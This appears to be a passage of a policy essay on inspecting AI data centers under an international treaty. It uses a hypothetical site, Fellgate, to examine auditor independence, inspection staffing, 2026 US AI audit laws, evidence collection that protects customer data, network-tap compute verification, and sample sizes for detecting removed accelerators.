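Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings sat just below it. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to make such a false report, a drop of 23 percentage points. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at the others, and the dirtiest plants had cut the most.

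Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two systems and still found the improvement, so better auditors do not explain it. The same firms were more honest when the plant could not choose, pay or dismiss them and when someone might check their readings.

The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, better-paid auditors could take bribes. With rechecks alone, plants would still choose their auditors, so an auditor could profit from a reputation for leniency. Auditors who were randomly assigned but paid too little would be honest but unable to afford to take samples.

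### What the trial can show about states

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries, and treaty inspection differs even more from the setting they studied. I still expect the result about how auditors are chosen and paid to apply, since it depends on ordinary incentives. An inspector whose next contract depends on Fellgate's government would have the same reason to be lenient as an auditor whose next contract depends on a textile plant.

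Rechecks should carry over too, at least for counting. If a treaty body sent a second team to a random 20% of inspected sites, an inspector who filed five false reports would have a 67% chance of at least one recheck, and one who filed ten would have an 89% chance. The second team would have to arrive soon, because accelerators can be moved. In Gujarat, the typical recheck came ten days after the audit. Ten days would be enough time to truck 625 servers out of Fellgate, so the first team would need to seal the racks or leave a camera behind for the second count to be a valid check on the first.

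Other parts of the reform depended on a regulator with power over the plants. Gujarat's pollution board could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off, so more truthful reports threatened the dirtiest plants. The plants also had to accept whichever auditor they drew. No regulator has that power over Fellgate's government. If a state faced no consequences after an honest report of a violation, it would have little reason to change its behavior, however well the treaty paid its inspectors.

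The trial also does not show how inspectors behave when they fear their own government more than they want the next contract. Random assignment stops a host from choosing a lenient inspector, but it does not stop a government from telling its nationals on the team to find a violation or to overlook one.

The right to object is compatible with random assignment only if the host objects before the draw. The host could strike names from the list once a year, up to the limit for each specialty, and the treaty body could then draw each team at random from the remaining names. A state could still benefit by striking every strict inspector, but it could not choose who inspected it.

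### Auditees who pay

In all four commercial schemes, the audited company pays the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider whether the same arrangement should govern audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. They want the fee to be independent of the result but do not think this is enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on favorable findings. They compare the danger to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

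Many of the paper's authors work for organizations that test AI models and could become auditors themselves, so they have an interest in a larger market. They still criticize the current market. Companies negotiate confidential contracts with their evaluators and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. An evaluator who upsets a company may not get access to its next model.

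The paper lists other possible payers, including insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and an industry-wide levy. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if an audit misses a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between the options, since there is little evidence on how each would work, but they call for progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026.

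Firms that audit only AI developers would struggle to meet the usual test of financial independence. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees may threaten its independence. Very few companies build the most advanced models. Six signed the White House accord, so a firm that audited only those six would get an average of 17% of its fees from each. It could meet the usual limit only by finding other kinds of client.

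An international inspectorate would have the same problem on a larger scale. International bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) get most of their money from member states, roughly in proportion to United Nations dues, of which the United States pays 22% and China about 20%. If the inspectorate were funded this way, the two states whose AI facilities would matter most would each supply a larger share of its budget than an accountant would accept from a single client, and either could weaken it by paying late. States could reduce the risk by paying several years in advance into a fund that no one member controls. Fellgate's government should certainly not pay the team that visits Fellgate.

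### National teams, an inspectorate or firms

Treaty parties could staff inspections with their own officials, employees of an international body, or people from accredited commercial firms. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, looks at past practice using an Uppsala University database that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The paper came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, and it shows more about what states have chosen than about what worked.

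In 95% of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties, the parties sent inspectors to each other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. An institution supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties, against 4.9% in bilateral ones. Since slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use an institution, this is a weaker precedent for having one under a multilateral AI treaty than Andersson Sundén and colleagues take it to be. They argue more convincingly that two states can arrange to inspect each other, but a hundred cannot easily arrange all the visits among themselves, and that a state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

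They also found that institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other, perhaps because an institution lasts long enough to maintain the equipment. This is a reason to favor an institution for Fellgate, where chips could leave the day after a visit.

An international inspectorate may have trouble hiring and keeping experts. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits employment to seven years.

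The gap seems to me a problem of pay scales more than of total cost. If an inspectorate needed 50 machine-learning specialists, paying each of them $500,000 instead of $130,000 would cost an extra $18.5 million a year, which is little for states with large AI industries. It is harder to say whether the other staff would accept colleagues who earn about four times as much. Many of the inspectors would not need to be machine-learning specialists, because data-center technicians and electricians can count servers, read power meters and trace cables.

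Accredited firms could supply both kinds of worker quickly, and their staff already know how to move through a shared building without disturbing its customers. But few people can assess advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of such models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what models can do, has about 21 to 50 staff, and Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Data laws, language and political suspicion also keep evaluators from working across borders. Brundage and colleagues know of no case in which an outside party tested a Chinese system before release.

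| | National teams | International inspectorate | Accredited firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Each state | The treaty body | A private company |
| Precedent | Nearly all bilateral arms treaties | Chemical and nuclear inspection | Commercial audits, none under an arms treaty |
| Host's main fear | Open spying for a rival | Staff who still answer to their home state | Pressure from the firm's home government, and work for competitors |
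| Other parties' main fear | Findings driven by politics | Slow hiring and unpaid dues | Leniency toward a future client |
| Most suitable work at Fellgate | Counting and monitoring under a two-state deal | Leading visits and signing the findings | Technical help under an inspector's direction |

An agreement between only the United States and China would probably use national teams. Each side would trust its own people and would know whom the other's inspectors worked for. With more parties, an inspectorate should lead and sign the findings. It could hire people from accredited firms for particular tasks, as the lead auditor does with specialist subcontractors in the scheme Brundage and colleagues propose. The firms should have no clients among the companies at the site. I would not let a firm lead, because its home government could pressure it as easily as it could pressure an official,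 and the firm, unlike the official, would have a commercial interest in the host's goodwill.

The treaty body would also need someone to check its work. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. To keep one country from capturing it, several governments would appoint and remove its board members. An inspectorate could use the same design, although states might resist a board that could overrule inspectors they had agreed to.

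### The AI audit laws of 2026

New American laws on auditing companies that develop AI may enlarge the pool of people with relevant experience, but none of them provides for checks on a country.

A new Illinois law creates demand for AI auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the largest developers to undergo independent audits, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Few companies that build advanced models are that large, so the law may create steady work for only a handful of audit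 teams.

California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Assembly Bill 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a public registry of auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bars unregistered people from auditing AI systems for compliance with state law. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while they audit it, and members of the public can report misconduct, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, was responsible at the company for the subject of the audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

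Registration mostly requires auditors to disclose their qualifications, services and procedures. As Mondaq describes the law, they do not have to pass an exam. The second bill, Senate Bill 813, is closer to accreditation because it lets the state designate organizations with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations. A company that volunteers for an audit can cite the audit in court if someone sues over harm from its model, though the audit does not decide the case.

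On 18 September, Newsom ordered the state to move faster and publish the criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027. The registry should also open in 2027, although Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. The order called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether verification organizations should work permanently inside the leading AI companies. If they did, California would be training people to work inside these companies for long periods without taking their secrets, which is very close to what a treaty would need.

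The White House accord's year-end deadline for hiring external auditors could add to demand sooner, but the accord is voluntary and nonbinding.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance opposed the California bills because they could add to regulatory fragmentation, while OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

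Even if the laws survive, the people they train will mostly be American residents working for American firms. The United States could use them on its own national team, and an inspectorate could recruit some of them. China would have good reason to strike them from its list unless it could nominate a similar number of its own specialists. That may be difficult, since Brundage and colleagues found little sign of independent evaluation there. A treaty that relied on trained people from both sides would probably have to fund their training.

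## Collecting evidence without seeing customer data

Once Fellgate's government has accepted an inspection team, the team has to find the answers it needs without taking away the data that customers keep at the site. Commercial data-center auditors work under the same restriction. They interview people, watch them work, examine records and repeat a control themselves, and they seldom need to open a customer's file.

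### Four ways to get evidence

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Requirements for Bodies Providing Audit and Certification of Information Security Management Systems* (2010) reprints the 2007 edition of the rules for firms that issue ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. A newer edition has replaced it, but its annex on evidence still explains all four methods clearly.

Interviews are the easiest evidence to collect. An auditor at Fellgate might ask a guard what he does when someone's badge fails at the door of a server hall. A good answer shows that the guard knows the rule, but not that he always follows it. Accounting standards therefore do not let a SOC 2 auditor conclude from interviews alone that a control worked, and a treaty inspector would have to assume that the staff had rehearsed their answers. Interviews are more useful for deciding where to look next, since a guard may mention a door that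 sticks open, which no log would show.

An auditor can observe a control directly, for example by standing at a door for an hour to see whether people badge in one at a time. The 2007 annex calls observation the best-quality evidence, and its examples include checking that a locked door is locked and that the assets an auditor sees are in the register. That ranking seems right for things that stay put but too high for habits, because people follow rules more carefully when an auditor is watching, and an hour is a tiny part of a year.

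Auditors spend a lot of time on records because records cover the whole year. At Fellgate they could examine every badge entry since the last audit. But the client keeps the records, so before relying on a report, a careful auditor watches an administrator run it, reads the date range and filters on the screen, and notes the number of rows. This catches a carelessly set filter but would not catch a badge system that a government had altered to drop certain entries.

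To repeat a control, the auditor might try the door to an AI hall with a badge that has no access, or work out from raw data which badges should have expired. The result is direct evidence, but only about that door at that moment. When software enforces the control, a single refusal is also good evidence about the rest of the year, provided that nobody changed the settings, because the system applies the same rule to every badge. If a guard turns away a stranger, that is much weaker evidence about what the guard on the next shift would do.

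According to the annex, auditors usually have to visit a site to judge its entry controls, because documents and interviews are not enough. They usually have to examine the computer system itself to check that people who leave lose their access. The present edition of the rules makes more allowance for remote audits and for organizations with few physical sites, according to its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of information security management systems* (2023). That suits a software company whose staff work from home, but it would be a poor model for Fellgate, where an inspector on a video call sees only what the host points the camera at.

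### Following one door through the records

Entry to a server hall shows how the methods work together. Suppose Fellgate's building owner runs the badge system and the cloud company decides who may enter the AI halls.

The auditor starts by reading the written policy, which says that only people on an approved list may enter, a manager reviews the list every three months, visitors need an escort, and staff who leave lose access within one business day. The auditor then confirms that someone with authority approved the policy and asks the security manager how it works in practice. This is evidence that the control exists on paper.

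The badge log shows whether people followed the access policy. Each line gives a badge number, a door, a time and whether the door opened. The auditor picks some entries and checks that each badge holder was on the approved list that day and that a manager had signed the approval.

The visitor log is usually a form at the front desk that records the visitor's name, employer, escort and times of arrival and departure. For each visitor in the sample, the auditor looks for the escort's badge at the same door at the same time. If a cooling engineer signed in at 10:05 and the escort's badge opened a door in another building at 10:10, the engineer was probably alone.

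A badge log shows which badge opened a door, but not who went through it. Camera footage can show two people entering on one badge, or a server leaving on a trolley, which the badge system would not record. But operators keep footage for a limited time. PCI DSS, for example, requires them to keep footage or door records from sensitive areas for only three months, so an auditor who arrives in December may find no footage from March.

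Finally, the auditor compares the badge log with each company's list of people who left. Suppose a technician left on a Friday and their badge opened an AI hall at 02:14 the following Wednesday. The cloud company should have deactivated the badge by the end of Monday, so the auditor records an exception. If the footage still exists, it might show a colleague using the badge, which is a different problem from a former employee returning.

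Different people keep these records, so hiding one night's entry would mean altering the owner's badge log and footage, the front desk's forms and possibly the cloud company's staffing records.

While a data-center customer cares whether intruders can get in, an inspector would want the same audit trail to check whether anyone with permission to be in the facility had a chance to remove accelerators or tamper with a monitoring device.

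### Why the auditor can leave customer data alone

Nobody in that example opened a customer's file, because records about the safeguard were enough to test it. Most technical controls can also be tested without reading customer data such as the retailer's card records. To check that the cloud company encrypts the retailer's disks, the auditor looks at the encryption setting and at who holds the keys. To check backups, the auditor watches staff restore a test file. To check that customers cannot reach each other's systems, the auditor reads the firewall rules and tries to connect from one test account to another.

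Auditors do sometimes see customer data. A QSA has to check that card numbers are not stored unprotected where they should not be, so they may search a sample of databases and log files and find real card numbers. Auditors sign confidentiality agreements partly because they may see customer data by accident.

Clients can reduce what an auditor sees in several ways, one of which is to mask fields in a record. For the test of departing staff, the auditor needs two dates and some way to tie them to the same person, but not the person's name. Blanking out the names would break that link, so the client can instead give each person a code and use it in every list. The auditor can ask to see the real names behind a few codes to check that the client assigned them honestly.

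If the client made the codes by putting six-digit staff numbers through a publicly known formula, anyone could run all one million possible numbers through it in about a second and match every code to a staff number. The client can prevent this by adding a secret key to the formula, or by assigning the codes at random and keeping the list secret.

Clients can also show records on a screen instead of handing over copies. The 2007 annex allows this, since auditors can get answers at the system console. The auditor sits next to an administrator, asks for particular records and writes down the record number, the date and the result. Because the auditor chooses the records on the spot, the client has less chance to tidy them up. But a colleague who later doubts the finding has only the auditor's notes, so auditors often want a copy or a screenshot of anything that failed.

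The client can also keep copies in a locked room on site, or in an online folder that the auditor can read but not download from. American regulators have examined some Chinese audit papers on view-only terms. The client could change the files after the auditor leaves. An inspector could guard against this by recording each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing the file changes the hash, and for a large file nobody can work backwards from the hash to the contents. The inspector would take home only the hashes, and if a dispute arose, the host would have to produce files that matched them.

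These methods would transfer well to door records and inventories, with one change. In a commercial audit, the client usually decides what to mask, and the auditor seldom suspects the client of masking a field to hide false information. Inspectors would need the right to choose some masked entries and see them in full, on a screen and under the host's supervision.

### Declaring in advance what the audit cannot see

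Some records are too sensitive to show even in this form. Under the 2007 edition, the certification firm must ask before the audit begins whether the client has any records it cannot make available because they contain confidential or sensitive information. The firm then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without them. If it cannot, it must tell the client that the audit will not take place until the client grants suitable access.

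The final draft of the current edition, ISO/IEC 27006-1, still has a clause titled "Access to organizational records". GLI's *ISO/IEC 27001 Audit Process Policy* (2026), the working rules of one certification firm, has a slightly broader version that covers any information about the management system, including how the client designed its controls and how well they work. The audit team leader and the audit program manager assess the effect of any missing information, and the manager can stop the audit from going ahead.

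If the AI developer's contract forbids the cloud company to show anyone the log of who opened the developer's files, the cloud company would tell the certification firm before the audit. The firm might accept the log settings and the same kind of log for a test account instead, or it might refuse to start the audit.

Under managed access, a host that withholds something must answer the inspectors' question in another way. The ISO/IEC 27006-1 rule contains no such duty. It has little need for one, because a client who offers nothing instead gets no certificate, but being denied a certificate would not persuade a state that preferred to avoid inspection.

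An AI agreement could combine substitutes settled in advance with alternatives arranged during a visit. The host would list beforehand the kinds of records it could not show and propose a substitute for each. The inspectorate would decide whether the substitutes were adequate, without a host veto. If something unforeseen came up during a visit, the host could still withhold it but would have to give the inspectors an alternative while they were there. Settling most of the list beforehand would leave less to dispute during the visit.

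An advance list of what inspectors may not see reveals to the other side where the secrets are, so it should name kinds of records rather than particular racks or people. A host could also list almost everything. An inspectorate that the host did not pay would be freer than a certification firm to report that such a list had made the inspectors' question impossible to answer.

### What safeguards cannot show

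Every control described so far, including door access, disk encryption and backups, could work perfectly while the developer trained a model that its government had promised not to train. Good security might even help hide the training, because fewer people could see what the accelerators were doing.

Records of computing jobs are more relevant to the inspector's question. The software that assigns work to Fellgate's servers logs who ran each job, on how many servers and for how long, and much of this information would remain in a redacted copy. But a log entry that describes a job as customer service chat does not prove that the description is accurate. Comparing the log with the site's power use would not reveal an undeclared job that ran under the name of a declared job of the same size.

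### What auditors ask of AI developers

Commercial audits are moving closer to the computing itself. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, which contains instructions for auditing companies that develop and train models.

Under the guidelines, the auditor obtains a complete list of the models that the company developed or modified during the period from its model registry and experiment-tracking software. The auditor checks the list against training job logs, stored model designs and the systems that deploy models, and confirms that the company records each model's lineage, meaning where the model came from.

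Auditors also check the logs, which should cover training, new versions, and access to training data or model weights, and should show who did what and when. Where feasible, the company should store training logs so that nobody can rewrite them. Auditors sample training workflows to see whether entries are missing, and they check that the clocks on different systems agree. Matching clocks would matter at Fellgate, where an inspector would have to line up the records of three companies. Under the guidelines, door logs should also tag entry to rooms with accelerators, and auditors should be able to match those entries to records of who used a model.

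An inspector can test whether a model registry is complete by checking it against the developer's training logs. If the logs showed a two-month job on 10,000 accelerators and no model in the registry matched it, the inspector would have reason to ask what the job produced. The test works because engineers create the two records for different purposes and seldom think about keeping them consistent.

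But the developer keeps both the registry and the logs, so it could hide a training run by leaving it out of both. An inspector at Fellgate could do better by comparing the developer's logs with the cloud company's job records and the building owner's power readings. An auditor hired by the developer has no particular reason to request those outside records.

The guidelines are weaker on physical security. For cameras, guards and cables at a data center that the developer rents, auditors mostly confirm that the developer has checked the cloud company's certificates and reports. They could finish the audit without visiting Fellgate. The cloud company's SOC 2 report might also exclude the building owner's controls, so possibly nobody who produced these documents has looked at the cables.

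If customers can have sensitive data removed from their logs, the commercial audit guidelines tell the auditor to examine some logs to check that the removal works. If company policy forbids this, the auditor can cite the policy and skip the check, though the guidelines suggest that logs from a test system can be used instead. A treaty could also allow test logs, but it could hardly let inspectors skip the check because of a policy, since a state could write a policy that forbids it.

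Other steps in the guidelines are more intrusive than a state would tolerate. Auditors may review the code of the training process in depth and examine how the company handles its data. A developer might allow that for an auditor it had hired and bound to secrecy, but not for an inspector from a rival country. The guidelines are also recent, and the Cloud Security Alliance expects auditors to adapt them using their own judgment, so audits of different developers may vary considerably.

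### Checking the devices that watch the accelerators

An inspector could learn what the accelerators computed if devices at the site recorded it in a form that both sides trusted. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes such a system in a working draft for MIRI, the institute where Scher and Thiergart wrote their report. The design assumes that both states are hostile and have the best hackers in the world. It works roughly like this:

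1. Network taps at Fellgate copy the traffic that enters and leaves each group of accelerators, and calculate hashes of it.
2. Only the hashes go to the inspecting state. The host keeps the traffic itself and receives an identical copy of the outgoing signal, so it can check that nothing else has left.
3. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random. The host must supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside Fellgate.
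4. At least three separate computer systems there, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, rebuild the piece of work, run it again and compare their answers.
5. If they agree, a very short result leaves the site, such as a confirmation that the chosen hashes raised no problem.

If the host cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. Other mismatches call for an investigation. The design would give inspectors evidence about individual pieces of computing, which the badge logs and model registries cannot provide, while keeping customer data in the building.

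The hashes are of little use unless the taps capture all the traffic. Cankaya therefore treats physical security as a prerequisite, and separates what must be monitored constantly from what can be inspected occasionally.

Continuous monitoring would cover who enters and leaves the data center, which devices they touch, the cabling of the taps, and the outer perimeter. Sensors would also monitor the servers for suspicious radio or sound signals, in case the host tried to send data out that way. Occasional inspections would cover the optical parts that split and direct the signals, the behavior of the sensors, who made each device, and any tamper seals.

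Much of this resembles work that data-center auditors already do, and it is probably the most promising use for them under a treaty. PCI DSS requires a shop to keep a list of its card readers with their serial numbers, and to inspect them regularly for tampering or swaps. A shop assistant with a list and a photograph can do this. Checking a network tap would take more skill, but the steps would be similar. Auditors working for the treaty body, under an inspector's direction, could test whether the host and the inspectorate had done four things.

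Auditors could check that the taps were installed as planned by comparing each one's serial number and position with an agreed drawing. They could check the wiring by tracing the fiber from the servers through the tap, looking for any cable that bypassed it, and then sending a known file through to see whether the tap produced the right hash. They could compare the numbers on the seals with the record from the last visit. They could test the guarding with the same badge logs, visitor forms and footage that they use for a server hall, but cameras would have to cover the taps as well as the doors because Cankaya requires a record of what people touch inside.

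None of these checks requires an auditor to read a model's weights, code or training data. The auditor would learn something about the network's layout, but this is much less sensitive than the weights, and the host could limit the exposure by showing only the part around each tap.

The amount of work looks manageable. For accelerators that run finished models, Cankaya suggests groups as small as a few hundred chips. With 400 chips in each group, Fellgate would have 250 groups. If a pair of auditors needed half an hour for each group, one pair would take 125 hours, and four pairs could finish in about four working days. Training would need larger groups, perhaps as large as the whole cluster, or taps on much faster internal links, so the number and difficulty of the checks could change considerably.

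### Where this transfer could fail

Auditors cannot certify that a chip inside a tap has no hidden flaws. Researchers have hidden flaws in chips by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, and these changes are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, each state trusts only chips made at home, whatever an inspection finds, and the system relies on each side's devices checking the other's. By signing, an auditor would confirm that the right box was in the right place and connected as drawn. The optical splitters are easier to verify because they can consist of little more than two strands of glass fused together, which an examiner can check with a microscope.

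An auditor also needs a written standard to test against, and none exists for these devices. Cankaya's draft does not cover the secure setup of the system, and it lists how to install and power the taps among its open questions. Some of the equipment does not exist as a product yet. Someone would have to write the installation standard first, and people who test finished data centers against engineering drawings would be good candidates to help.

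Even with a standard, the system would depend between visits on cameras, sensors and perhaps guards of mixed backgrounds. Cankaya wants to eliminate manual inspection where possible because it is slow and exposes secrets. Auditors therefore could not replace the cameras, but they would make sense for the installation, for occasional surprise visits and for checking that the guards and cameras had worked in the meantime.

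The hardest problem may be deciding whether a fault was accidental or deliberate. A broken seal could be the work of a spy or a careless technician. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if the parties treated every technical fault as a violation, but that deterrence would weaken if a cheater could always blame a malfunction. Auditors have some useful experience, because they regularly trace exceptions to causes such as a missed email or a badly written procedure. They have much less experience with clients who disguise deliberate violations as accidents. The inspectors would have to judge whether a fault was deliberate, using the auditors' account of its cause as one piece of evidence.

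### An evidence list for Fellgate

The table lists the evidence an inspection team might request at Fellgate. The substitutes depend on inspectors being allowed to pick a few masked entries and see them in full on site.

| Item | What it shows | What it could leak | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badge log for the AI halls | Who entered, through which door and when | Staff names and shift patterns | One code per person, the same in every list |
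| Visitor log | Which outsiders came in and who escorted them | Names of customers and suppliers | Coded names, with the type of business and the purpose of the visit |
| Camera footage of doors and taps | Whether people shared badges, moved servers or touched a tap | Faces, screens and equipment labels | Viewing on site of the times that inspectors choose, with cameras aimed away from screens |
| List of staff who left | Whether their access ended on time | Personal details and reasons for leaving | A code and two dates for each person |
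| Server inventory | How many accelerators the host declares, and where | Which customer rents which servers | Serial numbers and rack positions only, plus a count in person |
| Owner's delivery and removal records | Accelerators arriving or leaving between visits | Prices and suppliers | Type, quantity and date, read from the owner's own system |
| Power readings for each hall | Whether electricity use fits the declared servers | When the developer starts and stops training | Daily totals, with finer readings kept on site under a hash |
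| Network drawing | Whether the taps cover every outside link | The design of the developer's cluster | The part around each tap, viewed on site |
| Serial and seal numbers of the taps | Whether anyone has replaced or opened a device | Very little | None needed, though the host checks any photographs before they leave |
| Job records | What the cloud company says the accelerators did | Model names, sizes of training runs and research plans | Chip-hours by declared purpose |
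| Model lineage | Which data, code and earlier models went into each model | Research methods and unreleased products | Coded model names with links between them |
| Hashes from the taps | A fixed record that the host cannot rewrite later | The timing and volume of traffic | Hashes sent in batches or at random times |

The door and staff records should be the easiest to agree on, because audited companies already hand over similar ones every year. Power readings and job records would be harder, because their substitutes are coarse enough to hide both the developer's methods and a fairly small undeclared job. Without something like the network taps, the parties would have to choose between the risk of exposing those methods and the risk of missing such a job.

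Items that are harmless on their own can also be sensitive in combination. A rival might infer from daily power totals, delivery dates and a jump in night shifts that the developer was preparing its largest training run so far. The host should therefore judge the list as a whole before agreeing to it. The inspectors could help by requesting only the rows of the table that their question requires. A team counting accelerators would need the inventory, the delivery records and a walk through the halls, but not the model lineage.

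## Deciding how much to test, and testing live

An inspection team that knows which records to request must still decide how many to examine. Fellgate has declared 12,500 servers, and its door logs may grow by thousands of entries a day. Auditors examine a small sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. Their usual sample sizes are meant to show whether an operator is careful. An inspector who suspects that a government has hidden something needs a larger sample, and nuclear inspectors already have a formula for calculating its size.

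### Samples in a SOC 2 audit

The AICPA does not fix sample sizes for SOC 2. Each accounting firm sets its own, mostly according to how often a control runs. The table gives typical sample sizes for a 12-month audit.

| How often the control runs | Example at Fellgate | Times a year | Typical sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Test of the disaster plan | 1 | 1 |
| Quarterly | Manager's review of who may enter the AI halls | 4 | 2 |
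| Monthly | Test run of the backup generators | 12 | 2 to 4 |
| Weekly | Review of refused badges | 52 | 5 to 9 |
| Daily | Guard's round of the fence | 365 | About 25 |
| Many times a day | Escorting visitors | Thousands | 25 to 60 |
| Every time, by software | Badge system refuses an expired badge | Thousands | One test of each setting, plus a check on who can change it |

A small sample can easily miss a failure even when the list is short. If the manager skipped one of the four quarterly reviews, a sample of two would include the skipped review only half the time. Auditors test more items when a failure would do more harm, and they often extend a sample after finding an exception.

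### Who picks the sample

The client supplies the list, but the auditor chooses from it. If Fellgate's security manager picked the 25 visitor entries, he could pick 25 that he had already checked. Even an honest manager could bias the sample, because most people offer their tidiest examples when asked for a few. Careful auditors number the lines and use a random number generator, because their own choices could be biased too.

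Under a treaty, the host would also worry about how servers are chosen, because an inspector who could choose freely might visit the developer's newest servers every time and claim it was chance. To prevent this, the two sides could draw the sample together. Each would pick a long secret number and give the other a hash of it, which commits it to the number without revealing it. Then both would reveal their numbers, add them, and feed the total into a program that selects the servers. Neither side could steer the draw, because each had committed to its number before seeing the other's.

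The host should hand over the full inventory before the draw, and inspectors should reach the chosen racks soon afterward. With a night's warning, a host that had emptied some servers could refill the few chosen.

Inspectors would also want to choose some servers by judgment, for example in a rack that drew unusually little power. These should be in addition to the random sample, since the percentages below apply only to randomly selected servers.

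### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose an auditor checks 25 visitor entries and finds an escort every time. If a share p of all visitors that year had no escort, the chance of finding 25 clean entries would be (1 − p)^25. That chance is 10% when p is 8.8%, so at 90% confidence the auditor can rule out only rates above about 8.8%. At a site with 3,000 visitors a year, 264 of them could have had no escort. Sixty clean entries would lower the limit to 3.8%.

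This is probably good enough for a SOC 2 customer, because the auditor has also read the policy, interviewed the guards and watched them work, and one unescorted visitor seldom does much damage.

NAPPO, the North American plant-health organization, warns that sampling can never prove a pest is absent. It can only show, with a known level of confidence, that infestation is below some rate. Inspectors of plant shipments commonly use 99% confidence for plants that someone will grow and 80% to 95% for fruit, vegetables and cut flowers. The parties to an AI treaty would also need to choose a confidence level based on how much harm a missed violation could cause.

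### Counting servers at Fellgate

The harder case for sampling is a host that decides how much to falsify. Suppose Fellgate's government has taken the accelerators out of 125 servers, 1,000 chips in all, and sent them to a secret site. The empty servers remain in the racks and on the inventory, so 1% of the declared servers are misdeclared. (If the government had left servers off the inventory, as in the earlier example, no sample from the inventory could find them.)

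If 1% of the servers were empty, an inspector who opened 25 at random would have about a 22% chance (1 − 0.99^25) of finding at least one of them. A sample of that size is normal in a SOC 2 audit, but it would miss the removal nearly four times out of five.

It makes more sense to fix the chance of detection first and work out the sample from it. If inspectors draw n of the N servers at random, any particular empty server escapes with a chance of 1 − n/N. If there are d empty servers, the chance that all of them escape is close to (1 − n/N)^d. Let β be the largest chance of missing them all that the treaty parties will accept. Setting (1 − n/N)^d equal to β and solving for n gives:

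n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

At Fellgate, N is 12,500, and β is 0.05 if the parties want a 95% chance of detection. With 125 misdeclared servers, the formula gives a sample of 296 servers. The exact calculation, which accounts for the pool shrinking as inspectors draw from it, gives 295. With only 13 misdeclared servers, inspectors would have to open about 2,570 for the same chance of detection.

The table also shows the work involved, assuming that a pair of inspectors needs ten minutes per server and that a person-day is eight hours.

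| Accelerators removed | Servers affected (d) | Chance that 25 servers reveal it | Servers needed for 95% | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 625 | 72% | About 60 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 22% | About 295 | 12 |
| 104 | 13 | 2.6% | About 2,570 | 107 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.2% | 11,875 | 495 |

The number of tests needed depends much less on the size of the site than on the share of it that is false. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the items on an endless production line are defective, a tester needs 299 good results in a row, according to Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*. That is only four more than for Fellgate's 12,500 servers.

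The parties therefore have to agree on the smallest number of removed accelerators they want to detect. If it is 5,000, the number Scher and Thiergart use for a site that might join a covert training run, two inspectors could finish the count in little more than a day. If it is 100, the count would occupy a large team for weeks.

A state could respond by taking 100 accelerators from each of 50 sites. To counter this, inspectors could sample from a single list of all the state's declared servers. If a state declared a million accelerators in 125,000 servers and had emptied 625 of those servers, a random sample of about 600 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the emptied ones. The inspectors would spend most of their time traveling between sites and negotiating entry, rather than opening servers.

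### The same formula in nuclear safeguards

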